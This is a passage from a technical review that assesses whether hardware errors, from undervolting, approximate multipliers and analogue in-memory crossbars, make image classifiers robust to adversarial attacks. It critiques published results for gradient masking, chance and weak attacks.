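Another group relies on errors that do not repeat. Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh first used undervolting in *Stochastic-HMDs* (2021) to protect a malware detector from attackers who could only query it. They then applied the idea to image classifiers in *Lower Voltage for Higher Security* (2021) and published a fuller set of experiments as *SecureVolt* (2023). Their technique, which they call voltage overscaling, lowers the voltage without slowing the clock and needs no retraining.

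Islam and colleagues undervolted an Intel laptop processor and repeated the same multiplications to see what real faults look like. Errors appeared once they had lowered the voltage by 103 millivolts. The errors fell on different bits between repeats, and a multiplication that failed once was often correct the next time. The sign bit and the eight lowest bits never flipped. Addition and simple logical operations produced no errors because their circuits are shorter, so signals have time to arrive.

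The classifiers themselves ran in simulation, with random faults in the results of multiplications. AlexNet, an older and simpler network, gave these results on CIFAR-10 against the L₂ Carlini-Wagner attack:

| Fault rate | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy, attack computed on the noisy network (%) | Accuracy, attack computed on the error-free network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
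| 1 in 1,000,000 | 86.0 | 14.7 | 35.2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 84.8 | 81.1 | 77.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 75.6 | 24.8 | 64.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 19.3 | 20.9 | 29.2 |

The network appears to lose almost no accuracy under attack at the best fault rate, but the attack that ignored the noise did slightly more damage there than the one computed on the noisy network. The first tests of stochastic activation pruning showed the same sign of gradient masking. Islam and colleagues argue that the random faults disturb the attacker's gradient. If so, ten times as many faults should disturb it more, yet accuracy under the noisy-network attack then fell to 24.8%. They do not describe averaging the gradient over several runs, so the attack may have failed at the best fault rate.

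The MNIST result is also implausible as a measure of robustness. Accuracy stayed at about 78% as they raised ε as high as 1, although any classifier should be reduced to guessing well before that point. They also found that query-only attacks did more damage than attacks with full access, which Athalye and colleagues list as a symptom of gradient masking. This is weaker evidence, because some of the query-only attacks could make larger changes.

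The stated loss of clean accuracy, 1.4 to 2.9 points, is too low for the MNIST network, one of the five. Its figure of 2.65 points is for a fault rate of 1 in 100,000, but its best results against the Carlini-Wagner attack came at a rate of 1 in 10,000, where clean accuracy fell by 13.4 points.

The two groups' results for VGG16 are also far apart. Islam and colleagues report 68.3% accuracy on ImageNet under the L₂ Carlini-Wagner attack, without retraining, whereas Majumdar and colleagues corrected only 23 to 28% of such images before fine-tuning. The gap is even larger than it looks, because Majumdar and colleagues had probably selected images that the network already classified correctly. In some of their tests it still classified more than 90% of ordinary images correctly, although its clean accuracy is only about 71.5%. Differences in the faults and in the attacks' targets may account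 for some of the gap, but a simpler explanation would be that the attack failed in Islam and colleagues' tests.

### Undervolting only during training

Omidi and colleagues' finished network makes no hardware errors, so an ordinary PGD attack tests the whole defence without having to account for noise. However, the method requires undervolting throughout training, so it cannot protect an existing network.

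They first measured the errors of an undervolted Nvidia RTX 3090 by multiplying two arrays of numbers a billion times. Almost all the wrong bits were in the mantissa, which holds the digits of a floating-point number, and few were in the exponent, which sets its scale. The errors were so small that a trained network was nearly as accurate at low voltage as at normal voltage. Undervolting this graphics card during inference would therefore be unlikely to stop many attacks.

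During training, small errors can add up because every step builds on the last. Omidi and colleagues write the update of the weights w as

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η(∇L(wₜ) + δₜ)

where η is the learning rate and δₜ is the combined effect of the hardware errors on the gradient. They suggest that this noise steers training towards solutions that are less sensitive to small changes.

Omidi and colleagues used LeNet (a small network for digits), VGG-6 (a short version of VGG) and MobileNetV3 (a deeper network designed for phones). The datasets were MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained each network in four ways, combining ordinary or adversarial training with normal or reduced voltage. The reduced voltage was the lowest at which training reliably finished, so they did not select it for its robustness. They attacked the networks using PGD with 100 steps of 0.007, raising ε until accuracy approached zero.

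The undervolted networks were more accurate under attack in every comparison, including those with adversarial training. In the plotted curves, the gap in accuracy widens as the attack grows stronger, then closes when both networks fail. Omidi and colleagues do not state the size of any gain, but they describe the gain for MobileNetV3 as noticeably smaller and suggest that a deeper network absorbs more of the errors. If so, the method would help least on the larger networks that people use in practice.

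Their account leaves some doubt about how they made the attack images. In their threat model, the attacker has full knowledge of the deployed network, which implies a separate attack on each network. They write that they generated images from the conventionally trained network and then "repeated the pipeline" at low voltage, which probably means they also recomputed the attacks. If they instead reused the first images, the undervolted network would have had an advantage simply because the attack was aimed at a different network.

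LeNet and MobileNetV3 used 38.8% less power, while VGG-6 needed a slightly higher voltage and used 33.9% less. Both figures are almost exactly what would result if power scaled with the square of the voltage. A real graphics card also uses power for memory and loses some to leakage, so the figures may be calculated rather than measured. The savings apply only to training, because the finished network runs at full voltage.

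### Training luck

A larger doubt is that the results may be due to chance. Omidi and colleagues do not report how many times they trained each network, and their curves have no error bars. They gave each pair of networks the same random seed and starting weights so that voltage would be the only systematic difference, but in practice this does little to remove the effect of chance.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 twice under identical conditions except for one starting weight, which they changed by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. After three passes through the training data, the two networks' accuracies differed by more than 10 points. Their final accuracies were 90.0% and 90.12%, but the networks themselves were quite different. Over many repeats, a change of this size caused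 about as much variation as choosing a new random seed.

The first hardware error in an undervolted training run would have the same effect. Even two runs at normal voltage could diverge, because standard graphics-card software adds up numbers in a varying order. Summers and Dinneen found that this variation alone gave a standard deviation of 0.22 points in final accuracy, compared with 0.23 for new starting weights. In both cases, pairs of networks disagreed on more than 10% of test images.

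These figures are for clean accuracy. Adversarial accuracy may vary more, because attacked images lie closer to the decision boundary and small differences between networks can change their predicted labels. Without repeated runs, we cannot know how large a gap between two of Omidi and colleagues' curves would be meaningful.

The consistency of the results is some evidence that undervolting improves robustness. Three networks and two kinds of training give at least six comparisons, and if each were equally likely to favour either voltage, all six would favour undervolting only one time in 64. The many attack strengths along each curve add little evidence, because a network that happens to be more robust at one strength will usually be more robust at the next.

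The proposed mechanism also needs more support. Training on small random batches of images already adds noise to every gradient, probably far more than errors in the last digits of a multiplication do. The rare errors in the exponent might matter more, because a single one can change a number by a factor of two or much more. Omidi and colleagues do not separate the two kinds of error.

Repeating the experiment would take little compute, because the networks are small. If adversarial accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of one point, training ten networks at each voltage would give an estimate of the difference with a standard error of about 0.45 points. A third set, trained at normal voltage with simulated errors in the mantissa only, would test whether the exponent errors are responsible for any gain.

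## Approximate multipliers: errors that repeat exactly

An approximate multiplier makes errors even at full voltage, because its designers have removed parts of the circuit needed for exact results. If two inputs produce a wrong product, they produce the same wrong product on every run and on every chip of that design. In *Defensive Approximation* (2020), Guesmi, Baklouti and colleagues proposed using such a multiplier to defend against adversarial images.

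Approximate multipliers help to separate two explanations for why attacks fail on faulty hardware. One is model mismatch: the attacker computed the attack on the exact network, but the hardware runs a slightly different one. The other is randomness, which prevents even a fully informed attacker from predicting the next run. Because the multipliers' errors repeat exactly, randomness can't explain a failure. If an attack computed on the exact network fails, the cause must be either mismatch or a network that is harder to fool. Attacking the approximate network directly removes the mismatch.

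### An adder that ignores its carry

A binary multiplier works like long multiplication on paper, adding up shifted copies of one number. It does this with full adders, small circuits that add two bits, A and B, and the carry from the previous column. An exact adder outputs a sum bit and a carry bit, which is worth twice as much. Guesmi and colleagues used an adder that ignores the incoming carry and copies its other two inputs:

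Sum = B, carry out = A

The adder therefore outputs 2A + B instead of A + B + carry-in, so its error is A minus the carry-in. With A = 1, B = 0 and a carry-in of 0, the answer should be 1, but this adder gives 2. Across the eight possible inputs, it is right four times, too high twice and too low twice.

The errors are less balanced in a chain of these adders. Suppose four of them add 13 (binary 1101, on the A inputs) to 6 (0110, on the B inputs). The sum bits copy 0110 and the last carry copies the leading 1 of 13, so the result is 10110, or 22 instead of 19. With 5 (0101) on the A inputs, the result would be 6 instead of 11. The chain overshoots whenever the leading bit on the A inputs is 1.

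In a simple four-bit version of the multiplier that feeds each shifted copy to the A inputs, 13 × 10 comes out as 160 instead of 130, and any two numbers that begin with 1 give too large a product. This probably explains most of the bias in the full multiplier, because the mantissa of an ordinary floating-point number always begins with 1. Guesmi and colleagues tested their 32-bit design on 100 million random multiplications of numbers between −1 and 1, and 96% of the products were too large in absolute value. The average error was 33% of the correct product, and larger numbers generally produced larger errors.

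The approximate multiplier keeps the exponent exact, because errors there can ruin a network's accuracy. In circuit simulations, it used 51% less energy and took 71% less time than an exact multiplier.

### Attacks made on the exact network

Guesmi and colleagues simulated the multiplier in the convolution layers of two trained networks, without retraining them. Clean accuracy fell from 97.93% to 97.67% for LeNet-5 on MNIST and from 81% to 80% for AlexNet on CIFAR-10. They then tested the approximate networks on adversarial images that had fooled the exact ones.

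| Attack | Success on the exact networks (%) | Success on approximate AlexNet, CIFAR-10 (%) | Success on approximate LeNet-5, MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100 | 38 | 12 |
| PGD | 100 | 31 | 28 |
| DeepFool | 100 | 35 | 17 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100 | 17 | 1 |

These effects are large for a change that lowers AlexNet's clean accuracy by one point, and none of the protection comes from randomness. Carlini-Wagner images transferred worst, probably because they usually lie just across the decision boundary.

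The mismatch improves robustness only if it is large enough. When Guesmi and colleagues shortened the numbers to 16 bits but still multiplied them exactly, robustness did not improve. A network trained with 4-bit numbers had intermediate robustness. On CIFAR-10, FGSM attacks against it succeeded 60% of the time, PGD attacks 74% and Carlini-Wagner attacks 68%.

An attacker who knows nothing about the multiplier can still overcome mismatch by pushing images further past the decision boundary. The high-confidence attacks described in the previous section worked this way against a version of defensive approximation that Samavatian and colleagues built with seven other multipliers. Samavatian and colleagues also point out that an attacker could reproduce a multiplier's errors.

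### Attacks made on the approximate network

Guesmi and colleagues next gave the attacker full access to the approximate LeNet-5. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner still found adversarial images, but they had to change the original digits more. The average L₂ distance from the original rose by 5.12 for DeepFool and 1.23 for Carlini-Wagner. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, those increases are about 0.18 and 0.04 per pixel.

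Each image took five to six days to make because the multiplier had to be simulated in software, so the researchers used only these two attacks and a limited number of images.

Even a few successes prove that adversarial images for the approximate network exist. They don't establish how much larger the changes need to be, because a better attack might find smaller ones. The gap between the two attacks suggests that DeepFool was working badly. Its linear approximation is a poor fit for a multiplier whose output jumps as its inputs change. Since an attacker can choose the better method, 1.23 is the more relevant increase, and it may still be too high.

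The time limit also has nothing to do with the defence. On a real chip, the approximate network would run faster than the exact one, so an attacker with the chip could test images quickly.

In *Defending with Errors*, Guesmi, Alouani and colleagues (2022) ran larger white-box tests with a 16-bit version of the multiplier. They attacked images that the exact networks had classified correctly. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.06, accuracy was 80% under FGSM and 90% under 40 steps of PGD. On MNIST at ε = 0.5, it was 80% under FGSM and 85% under PGD.

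The MNIST figures cannot reflect real robustness, because an attacker at ε = 0.5 can turn every digit plain grey. PGD also did less damage than FGSM. Both results are symptoms of gradient masking. They occurred because, as Guesmi and colleagues report, the gradient with respect to the pixels was almost zero for many images, so the attack had no direction to follow.

They acknowledge that an adaptive attack should be possible, because the errors do not change between runs on the same input. The attacker could compute the gradient as if the multiplication were exact, which is the method that finally defeated stochastic activation pruning, and would not need to average over runs. Nobody appears to have published a test of this attack on this multiplier.

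### Does higher confidence explain the robustness?

Guesmi and colleagues attribute the robustness to the approximate network's greater confidence. A convolution filter gives a large output when the picture matches its pattern, and the approximate multiplier enlarges large products the most, so strong features stand out more. This should widen the gap between the probabilities of the true category and the most likely wrong one, giving an attacker a larger gap to close. In a sample of 1,000 MNIST images, the gap exceeded 0.8 for 74.5% on the approximate network and for fewer than 20% on the exact one.

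But greater confidence does not necessarily make an image harder to attack. Suppose a network with two categories gives an image scores of 2 and 1. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 73% and 27%, a gap of 0.46. If the hardware triples every score, the probabilities become 95% and 5%, and the gap grows to 0.91. Tripling does not change which score is higher for any image, so the decision boundary stays in the same place and the same attacks succeed.

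Larger scores could, however, explain the vanishing gradients. With the usual loss, the gradient shrinks as the probability of the wrong categories falls. In 32-bit arithmetic, that probability rounds to zero once the true category's score leads by about 104. If every product in ten layers were 33% too large, the scores would grow about 17-fold, and a lead of 7 would become about 120. An attacker could avoid this by dividing the scores by a constant before computing the loss. Defensive distillation also inflated the scores, and the Carlini-Wagner attack got past it by using the scores instead of the probabilities.

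The appendix to *Defensive Approximation* contains a better test of the confidence theory. Guesmi and colleagues compared their multiplier with HEAP, an earlier and more accurate design of theirs. HEAP's products were too large in only 34% of cases, and it lowered the feature scores instead of raising them. If confidence were the main cause, HEAP should have given little protection, yet it blocked most of the transferred attacks on MNIST:

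| Attack made on the exact LeNet-5 | Success with HEAP (%) | Success with the main design (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16 | 12 |
| PGD | 30 | 28 |
| DeepFool | 18 | 17 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 6 | 1 |
| JSMA (changes few pixels) | 42 | 9 |
| Local search (uses only the scores) | 41 | 18 |

Model mismatch explains the first four rows without an effect from confidence. The last two rows could also reflect a second effect, but the main design's average error was almost three times as large as HEAP's, which would make its mismatch larger too.

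### Eight other multipliers

If mismatch were enough, other approximate multipliers should also block attacks computed on the exact network. Siddique and Hoque (2021) tested this in *Is Approximation Universally Defensive Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks?*, using 8-bit multipliers from the public EvoApprox8b library. They tried one exact and eight approximate multipliers in the convolution layers of LeNet-5, leaving out any that reduced clean accuracy below 90%. They then ran ten attacks at strengths from 0 to 2. The attacker used the exact network and did not know about the approximation.

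The table gives accuracy under PGD on MNIST for the exact multiplier and three of the approximate ones, named by their library codes.

| Attack strength (ε) | Exact (%) | 96D (%) | L40 (%) | JV3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 98 | 98 | 90 | 93 |
| 0.05 | 97 | 96 | 85 | 70 |
| 0.10 | 93 | 91 | 72 | 74 |
| 0.15 | 80 | 75 | 45 | 73 |
| 0.20 | 59 | 54 | 24 | 32 |

None of the eight approximate multipliers beat the exact one at any attack strength in this test, even though the attack was aimed at a different network. Multipliers with small errors behaved much like the exact one, and those with larger errors mostly did worse.

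The paper's headline result is a 53% loss of accuracy under an attack that reduces the image's contrast without using gradients. At a strength of 1.5, the attack barely affected the exact network, which stayed at 98%. Siddique and Hoque attribute the loss to L40, but their detailed results show L40 at 87% and JV3 at 45%. The 53 points are the gap between JV3 and the exact network. JV3 itself fell 48 points from its clean accuracy of 93%. The result still shows that approximation can make a classifier fragile to a change that an exact one handles easily.

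Siddique and Hoque used different multipliers, so their results do not refute the original experiment. In a preliminary test, a ninth multiplier, L1G, improved LeNet-5's accuracy under PGD but made it much worse under contrast reduction. The clearest failures were on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, their approximate AlexNets performed about as well as the exact one, which does not support a defence either.

The pattern of the errors seems to matter more than their average size. L40's mean error is 1.54% of the largest possible product, compared with about 8% for Guesmi and colleagues' main design, but L40 reduced LeNet-5's clean accuracy far more. Errors that grow in proportion to the product act partly like a change of scale, which a network can tolerate. Other kinds of bias can do severe damage. *Approximate Multiplier Induced Error Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports simulations in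 which multiplier errors reduced top-5 accuracy (how often the true category is among the five highest scores) from above 80% to below 10% in three ResNets, mainly because of bias.

Even the main design's bias builds up in deeper networks. When Guesmi and colleagues used the 16-bit version in every layer, AlexNet lost 14% of its accuracy and VGG-11 on ImageNet lost 26%. Making just the first convolution layer exact recovered 12% and 23%, so they kept that layer exact in their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet attack tests. The hybrid-memory search, by contrast, put its small, low-order errors in the earliest layers, so the best layer for noise evidently depends on the kind of errors introduced.

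### Later tests

Newer experiments have mostly found small or inconsistent gains. *Exploring DNN Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks Using Approximate Multipliers* (Askarizadeh, Farahmand and colleagues, 2024) tested six configurations of two newer multipliers, DRUM and scaleTRIM. It reports gains of up to about 10 points under attack, but one version of DRUM lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by as much as 30 points. That version also reduced the network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.54% to 86.16%.

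The tests were too small to establish the gains. For LeNet-5, the reported gain is 1.5625 points, or one image in 64, and the reported losses are also multiples of 1/64. The changes for the larger networks are mostly even whole numbers of percentage points, which would fit a sample of 50 images. If so, a gain of 10 points is five images, and that gain was picked out from results for many combinations of attack, strength and multiplier.

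A larger experiment found smaller gains. *Leveraging Quantization and Approximate Computing to Enhance Adversarial Defense* (Elias, 2025) used a genetic algorithm to choose one of a multiplier's 256 approximation levels for each layer of a ResNet-32. On CIFAR-10, approximation raised adversarial accuracy by 2 to 6 points over using 8-bit numbers alone. Clean accuracy did not fall with the 2-point gain but fell by 2 points with the 6-point gain. Each search could evaluate up to 1,500 designs, so some of the 2-point gain may be luck.

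Elias also describes *Increasing Robustness against Adversarial Attacks through Ensemble of Approximate Multipliers* (2022), which classifies each image with one exact multiplier and up to 12 approximate ones, then averages the outputs or takes a vote. Adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 15 to 45 points, depending on the attack, but the full ensemble takes 13 times as long as a single run. Because the 13 networks are fixed, an attacker could include all of them in the loss.

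Reversing the transfer test gives the most direct evidence on mismatch. In *Secure and Efficient Deep Learning*, Della Torca made adversarial images on approximate networks and found that they also fooled exact and quantised ones. If images transfer well from an approximate network to an exact one, the two must share many weaknesses that this kind of approximation does not remove. His approximate networks resisted gradient attacks somewhat better than the originals but remained vulnerable.

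*Robust DCNN* (2026) also uses a genetic algorithm to choose a multiplier for each layer, but reports more favourable results. It reports that ResNet-50 improved by 31% in accuracy and 30% in robustness at an attack strength of 0.15. An ordinary ResNet-50 already classifies over 93% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so on that dataset the 31% could not be a percentage-point gain in clean accuracy.

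## Analogue memory chips: noise that is always present

An analogue memory chip stores weights as electrical conductances and computes with currents. Neither is ever exact, so the chip makes errors even at its rated voltage. These errors shift a result slightly rather than flipping a bit, but they are relevant here because IBM researchers have attacked an image classifier running on a real analogue chip, whereas the results for hybrid memory and for undervolting during inference came from simulated errors.

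### Multiplying with currents

A crossbar multiplies a layer's inputs by its weights and adds up the products in a grid of wires. Each input sets the voltage of one row, and a memory device at each crossing connects that row to a column. The device's conductance, which measures how easily it lets current through, represents a weight. By Ohm's law, the current through a device is its voltage times its conductance, and all the currents in a column add up:

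Iⱼ = Σᵢ VᵢGᵢⱼ

For example, if two rows are at 0.2 and 0.1 volts and their devices have conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens, the column receives 2 + 3 = 5 microamps. A converter at the bottom of the column turns this current into a digital number. The chip saves energy because it doesn't move the weights out of the grid.

The crossbar's wires and the circuits at its edges have some resistance, so the devices receive less than the full voltage and the column current is usually too small. In *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) measured the average shortfall in the output as a fraction of the correct value. The shortfall is larger in larger crossbars and smaller when the devices have higher resistance.

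The devices add errors of their own. Programming sets each conductance only approximately, and that error stays fixed until someone reprograms the device. The conductance also fluctuates from one reading to the next and drifts over days.

### Simulated crossbars and informed attackers

Roy and colleagues simulated ordinary trained networks on three crossbars without retraining them. Their simulator used a small neural network, trained on circuit simulations, to predict each output current from the voltages and conductances. In this simulator, the same inputs always produce the same errors, as in an approximate multiplier.

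The table gives results for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 under 30 steps of PGD at ε = 1/255. The attacker knew the network's weights in both cases. In the last column, the attacker also used a simulation of the crossbar in the bottom row.

| Hardware running the network | Average shortfall | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy, attack computed on the digital network (%) | Accuracy, attack computed on the bottom crossbar (%) |
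|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 0 | 92.44 | 19.64 | – |
| 64 × 64 crossbar, 300 kΩ devices | 0.07 | 90.35 | 17.56 | 43.45 |
| 32 × 32 crossbar, 100 kΩ devices | 0.14 | 90.42 | 46.12 | 31.78 |
| 64 × 64 crossbar, 100 kΩ devices | 0.26 | 88.34 | 54.98 | 28.84 |

Against an attacker who ignored the hardware, the least accurate crossbar gained 35 percentage points of accuracy at an attack strength of 1/255, which is only an eighth of the usual test strength. At 2/255, its accuracy was 17.22%, compared with 0.51% for the digital network. The crossbars did not help against stronger attacks.

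The informed attacker ran each image forward through the simulated crossbar, recorded the activations and computed the gradient as if the multiplications had been exact. This attack removed about three quarters of the gain, leaving the crossbar 9.2 points above the digital network. At 2/255, the remaining advantage was 1.36 points. On CIFAR-100 at 1/255, it was 3.95 points, but the crossbar lost almost 16 points on ordinary images. On ImageNet, the advantage was 0.4 points, or four images in the 1,000 tested.

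Even these small gains may be too high, because the attacker's gradient was approximate. A better approximation might remove them.

Roy and colleagues conclude that using the wrong hardware model can be worse for an attacker than using none. Their results support this for the 300 kΩ crossbar, where accuracy was 43.45% under the attack designed for the wrong crossbar and 17.56% under the attack designed for digital hardware. (Their discussion gives the second figure as 0.60%, which is the ImageNet result in their table.) This crossbar computes so accurately that the digital network is a better model of it than the wrong crossbar is. For the 32 × 32 crossbar, however, the wrong model helped the attacker, reducing accuracy from 46.12% to 31.78%. An attacker who is unsure of the hardware can try both kinds of image.

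Roy and colleagues also tested an attacker who had no access to the weights. The attacker submitted images, trained three substitute networks to imitate the category scores that came back, and ran PGD on the substitutes. When the scores came from digital hardware, the least accurate crossbar correctly classified 30.35% of the resulting CIFAR-10 images at 4/255, compared with 18.91% for the digital network. When the scores came from that crossbar instead, its accuracy fell to 1.27%, far below the digital network's. On CIFAR-100 its accuracy fell from 12.59% to 2.17%, compared with 9.88% for the digital network.

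The new substitutes seem to have produced a stronger attack in general, so this result does not necessarily mean that the crossbar made the network easier to fool. The 18.91% baseline comes from the original attack, and Roy and colleagues do not report how the digital network did against the new one. But the nearly exact 300 kΩ crossbar also fell to 1.95%, so the digital network would probably have done just as badly. Either way, the crossbar's errors gave no protection once the attacker could learn from its outputs.

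The study's largest gain was against Square Attack, which changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that raise the loss. On images made at 4/255 by querying the digital network, that network's accuracy was 9.29%, while the 32 × 32 crossbar's was 73.79%. Square Attack stops as soon as the label changes, so many of its images probably lie just past the digital network's decision boundary, where a slight change to the network can restore the correct label. This is probably also why Carlini-Wagner images transferred poorly to approximate multipliers.

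Rounding the input pixels to 4 bits is much simpler than using a crossbar and gave about the same protection. It left 55.29% accuracy under the noise-unaware PGD attack at 1/255, compared with 54.98% for the least accurate crossbar, and kept clean accuracy 1.5 points higher. The crossbar's advantage is that its errors are already present for anyone who uses one to save energy.

### When hardware-made attacks do less damage

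Bhattacharjee and colleagues simulated crossbars as well as hybrid memory. They included wire resistance and 10% random variation in the devices' conductances. They attacked two VGG networks with FGSM and PGD, making some adversarial images on the exact software network and others on the simulated crossbar, then tested both kinds on the crossbar.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial loss was about 10 to 15 points lower on the crossbars than in software. *Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2020), an earlier account of the crossbar work, reports similar gains and adds a third dataset, Tiny ImageNet. These figures have the weakness described earlier, that adversarial loss also falls when the hardware classifies fewer ordinary images correctly.

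PGD images made on the crossbar did less damage than those made in software, by more than 4 points on CIFAR-10 and more than 7 on CIFAR-100. As with stochastic activation pruning, an informed attack that does less damage than an uninformed one suggests gradient masking, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues count the difference as greater robustness.

Adversarial loss also rose suspiciously little with attack strength. On the 16 × 16 crossbar, under the hardware-made attack, it was 71.78 points at 2/255 and 73.92 points at 32/255. One explanation is that the attack already fooled the network on nearly every image at 2/255. Adversarial loss would then almost equal clean accuracy, and the lower loss on the 64 × 64 crossbar, 67.92 points, would mostly show that it classified fewer ordinary images correctly. The other explanation is that the network still classified many images correctly at 2/255,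 in which case the attack must have stalled, because one 16 times as strong should have done much more damage. Neither explanation supports the claim that larger crossbars are more robust.

### Adversarially trained networks on crossbars

Crossbar errors alone don't stop attacks at the usual strength, so a designer might combine them with adversarial training. Tao, Roy and colleagues tested this combination with the same simulator in *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars* (2021). They trained networks on PGD images of a fixed strength, then attacked them with 50 steps of PGD computed on the digital version of each network.

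The table shows accuracy for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10. The first figure in each cell is for digital hardware and the second is for the 64 × 64 crossbar with 100 kΩ devices.

| Training | Clean images (%) | Attack at 2/255 (%) | Attack at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.85 → 86.51 | 1.02 → 6.53 | about 0 → about 0 |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 84.55 → 75.98 | 69.42 → 66.26 | 16.2 → 27.79 |
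| Adversarial, 6/255 | 75.22 → 69.27 | 67.25 → 62.88 | 37.69 → 42.2 |

The crossbar made the adversarially trained networks worse against the weak attack and better against the strong one. Tao and colleagues report that it began to help roughly where the attack became stronger than the one used in training, but a CIFAR-100 network trained at 6/255 still lost 1.91 points under attack at 8/255. The margin model of the hybrid-memory errors gave the same general pattern.

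Adversarial training also made the networks more sensitive to hardware errors. Across all the networks tested on this crossbar, clean accuracy fell by an average of 10.3 points with adversarial training and 6.4 without it. To find out why, Tao and colleagues measured each layer's relative error as |Z − Z′|²/|Z|², where Z is the layer's digital output and Z′ is its crossbar output. In the later layers, this error was higher in adversarially trained networks. Their ReLU functions also filtered out less of the error, so more of it reached the final scores.

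Tao and colleagues suggest that light adversarial training plus a crossbar can be better than heavy training on the same crossbar. In their table, heavy training on digital hardware appears to be better still. The network trained at 2/255 has 75.98% clean accuracy on the crossbar, almost the same as the 75.22% of the network trained at 6/255 on digital hardware. Against attacks at 8/255, the crossbar network is 27.79% accurate and the digital one 37.69%. This comparison favours the crossbar, because the attacker had an exact copy of the digital network but ignored the crossbar's errors.

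To compare crossbar errors with ordinary random noise, Tao and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to every layer's output on digital hardware, matching the mean and standard deviation of the crossbar's errors in that layer. The Gaussian noise improved robustness by at most 4.85 points, compared with up to 11.59 on the crossbar, so robustness depends on more than the size of the errors. Crossbar errors depend on the weights and inputs and tend to reduce the outputs, so they change the network in a consistent way, while random errors partly cancel. Random flips in low-order bits are probably closer to the Gaussian noise, so the crossbar gains may overstate how much robustness bit errors of the same size could add.

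### A test on a real chip

Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, ran the attacks on an IBM research chip. The journal version, Lammie and colleagues (2025), appeared in Nature Communications in February 2025. The chip has 64 cores and holds about 4.2 million weights in phase-change memory, which stores data in a material that can switch between a glassy and a crystalline state. Each memory device can hold several levels rather than just 0 or 1 (*The Role of Phase-Change Memory in Edge Computing and Analog In-Memory Computing*). The chip uses four devices per weight, two for the positive part and two for the negative part.

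Before moving a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 to the chip, Lammie and colleagues retrained it with random noise in its weights. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.08, based on measurements of the hardware. Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues explain in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2020) that without special training, device noise and variation would significantly reduce accuracy. Lammie and colleagues write that the robustness requires no change to the usual training process. That is true for analogue chips, but an ordinary network would still need retraining.

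The retraining itself made the network harder to attack in software. To separate this effect from the chip's, Lammie and colleagues also ran the retrained network in software and on a simulated digital accelerator with 4-bit weights. Majumdar and colleagues' undervolting study had no such control.

| Network and hardware | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original network, software | 88.42 |
| Retrained with noise, software | 87.80 |
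| Retrained with noise, 4-bit digital accelerator | 86.56 |
| Retrained with noise, simulated analogue chip | 84.85 |
| Retrained with noise, real analogue chip | 84.31 |

The real chip was 4.11 points less accurate on ordinary images than the original network, which means about 35% more mistakes.

The attacks were PGD, Square Attack and OnePixel, which changes only a few pixels. The last two use only the network's outputs, so masked gradients alone cannot stop them. For the main test, Lammie and colleagues used a simulation of the chip to make the adversarial images for the real one. They attacked every other version of the network directly.

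They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that get a wrong label after the attack:

success rate = (images correct before the attack and wrong after it) / (images correct before the attack)

The success rate avoids the main weakness of adversarial loss. Lammie and colleagues found that the PGD success rate stayed between 85% and 87% as training raised a network's clean accuracy from 64% to 88%. But a lower success rate does not always mean that more attacked images get the right label. If an attack succeeds against half the images that the digital accelerator classifies correctly, 43.3% of all images keep the right label. The analogue chip classifies fewer images correctly before the attack, so the success rate there would have to be below 48.7% for more images to keep the right label.

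All three attacks succeeded least often against the chip, followed by the digital accelerator, the retrained software network and the original network. Attack strength and the number of steps increased together in these tests, so the results are hard to compare with those of the usual tests at 8/255. The simulated chip's results were close to the real chip's, which gives some confidence in the experiments that used only the simulation.

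### Noise in outputs and noise in weights

Real analogue chips have noise in both the weights and the outputs. *ASSERT* (2026), which uses measurements from several physical chips, models the two separately. It attributes the weight noise to programming errors, leakage and fluctuations in the devices, and the output noise to the converters and other rapid fluctuations.

Lammie and colleagues simulated the IBM chip with one source of noise at a time to find out which kind gives more protection. They adjusted each source until it lowered clean accuracy by 5 points, then attacked the network with PGD. Noise in the outputs gave more protection than noise in the weights. With both kinds present, robustness fell steadily as weight noise made up a larger share of the total. The full chip, which has both, was between the two extremes in robustness.

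Lammie and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the effect of weight noise depends on the input. If a column has inputs xᵢ and each weight has independent noise with standard deviation σ_w, the error in the result has variance

σ_w² · Σᵢ xᵢ²

so it shrinks when the inputs are small. Output noise has the same variance σₒ² for every input. Suppose both kinds produce an error with a standard deviation of 1 when the squared inputs add up to 100. If they add up to only 4, the error from weight noise falls to 0.2, but the error from output noise is still 1. Output noise may therefore do more to obscure the small changes that an attack makes where the signal is weak. Lammie and colleagues do not test this explanation.

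The finding matters for the hybrid-memory design because output noise enters an activation just before the chip stores it. Bit errors in stored activations resemble output noise in another way, since flipping the bit worth 16 changes a number by 16 whether it is large or small.

Moitra and Panda gave no figures for their comparison of activation errors with weight errors, and the activation errors could have disturbed the network more. Lammie and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the two at the same loss of clean accuracy. But their noise followed a bell curve and was not confined to a few early layers, so the result supports putting errors in activations rather than weights, but does not confirm the size of the hybrid-memory gains.

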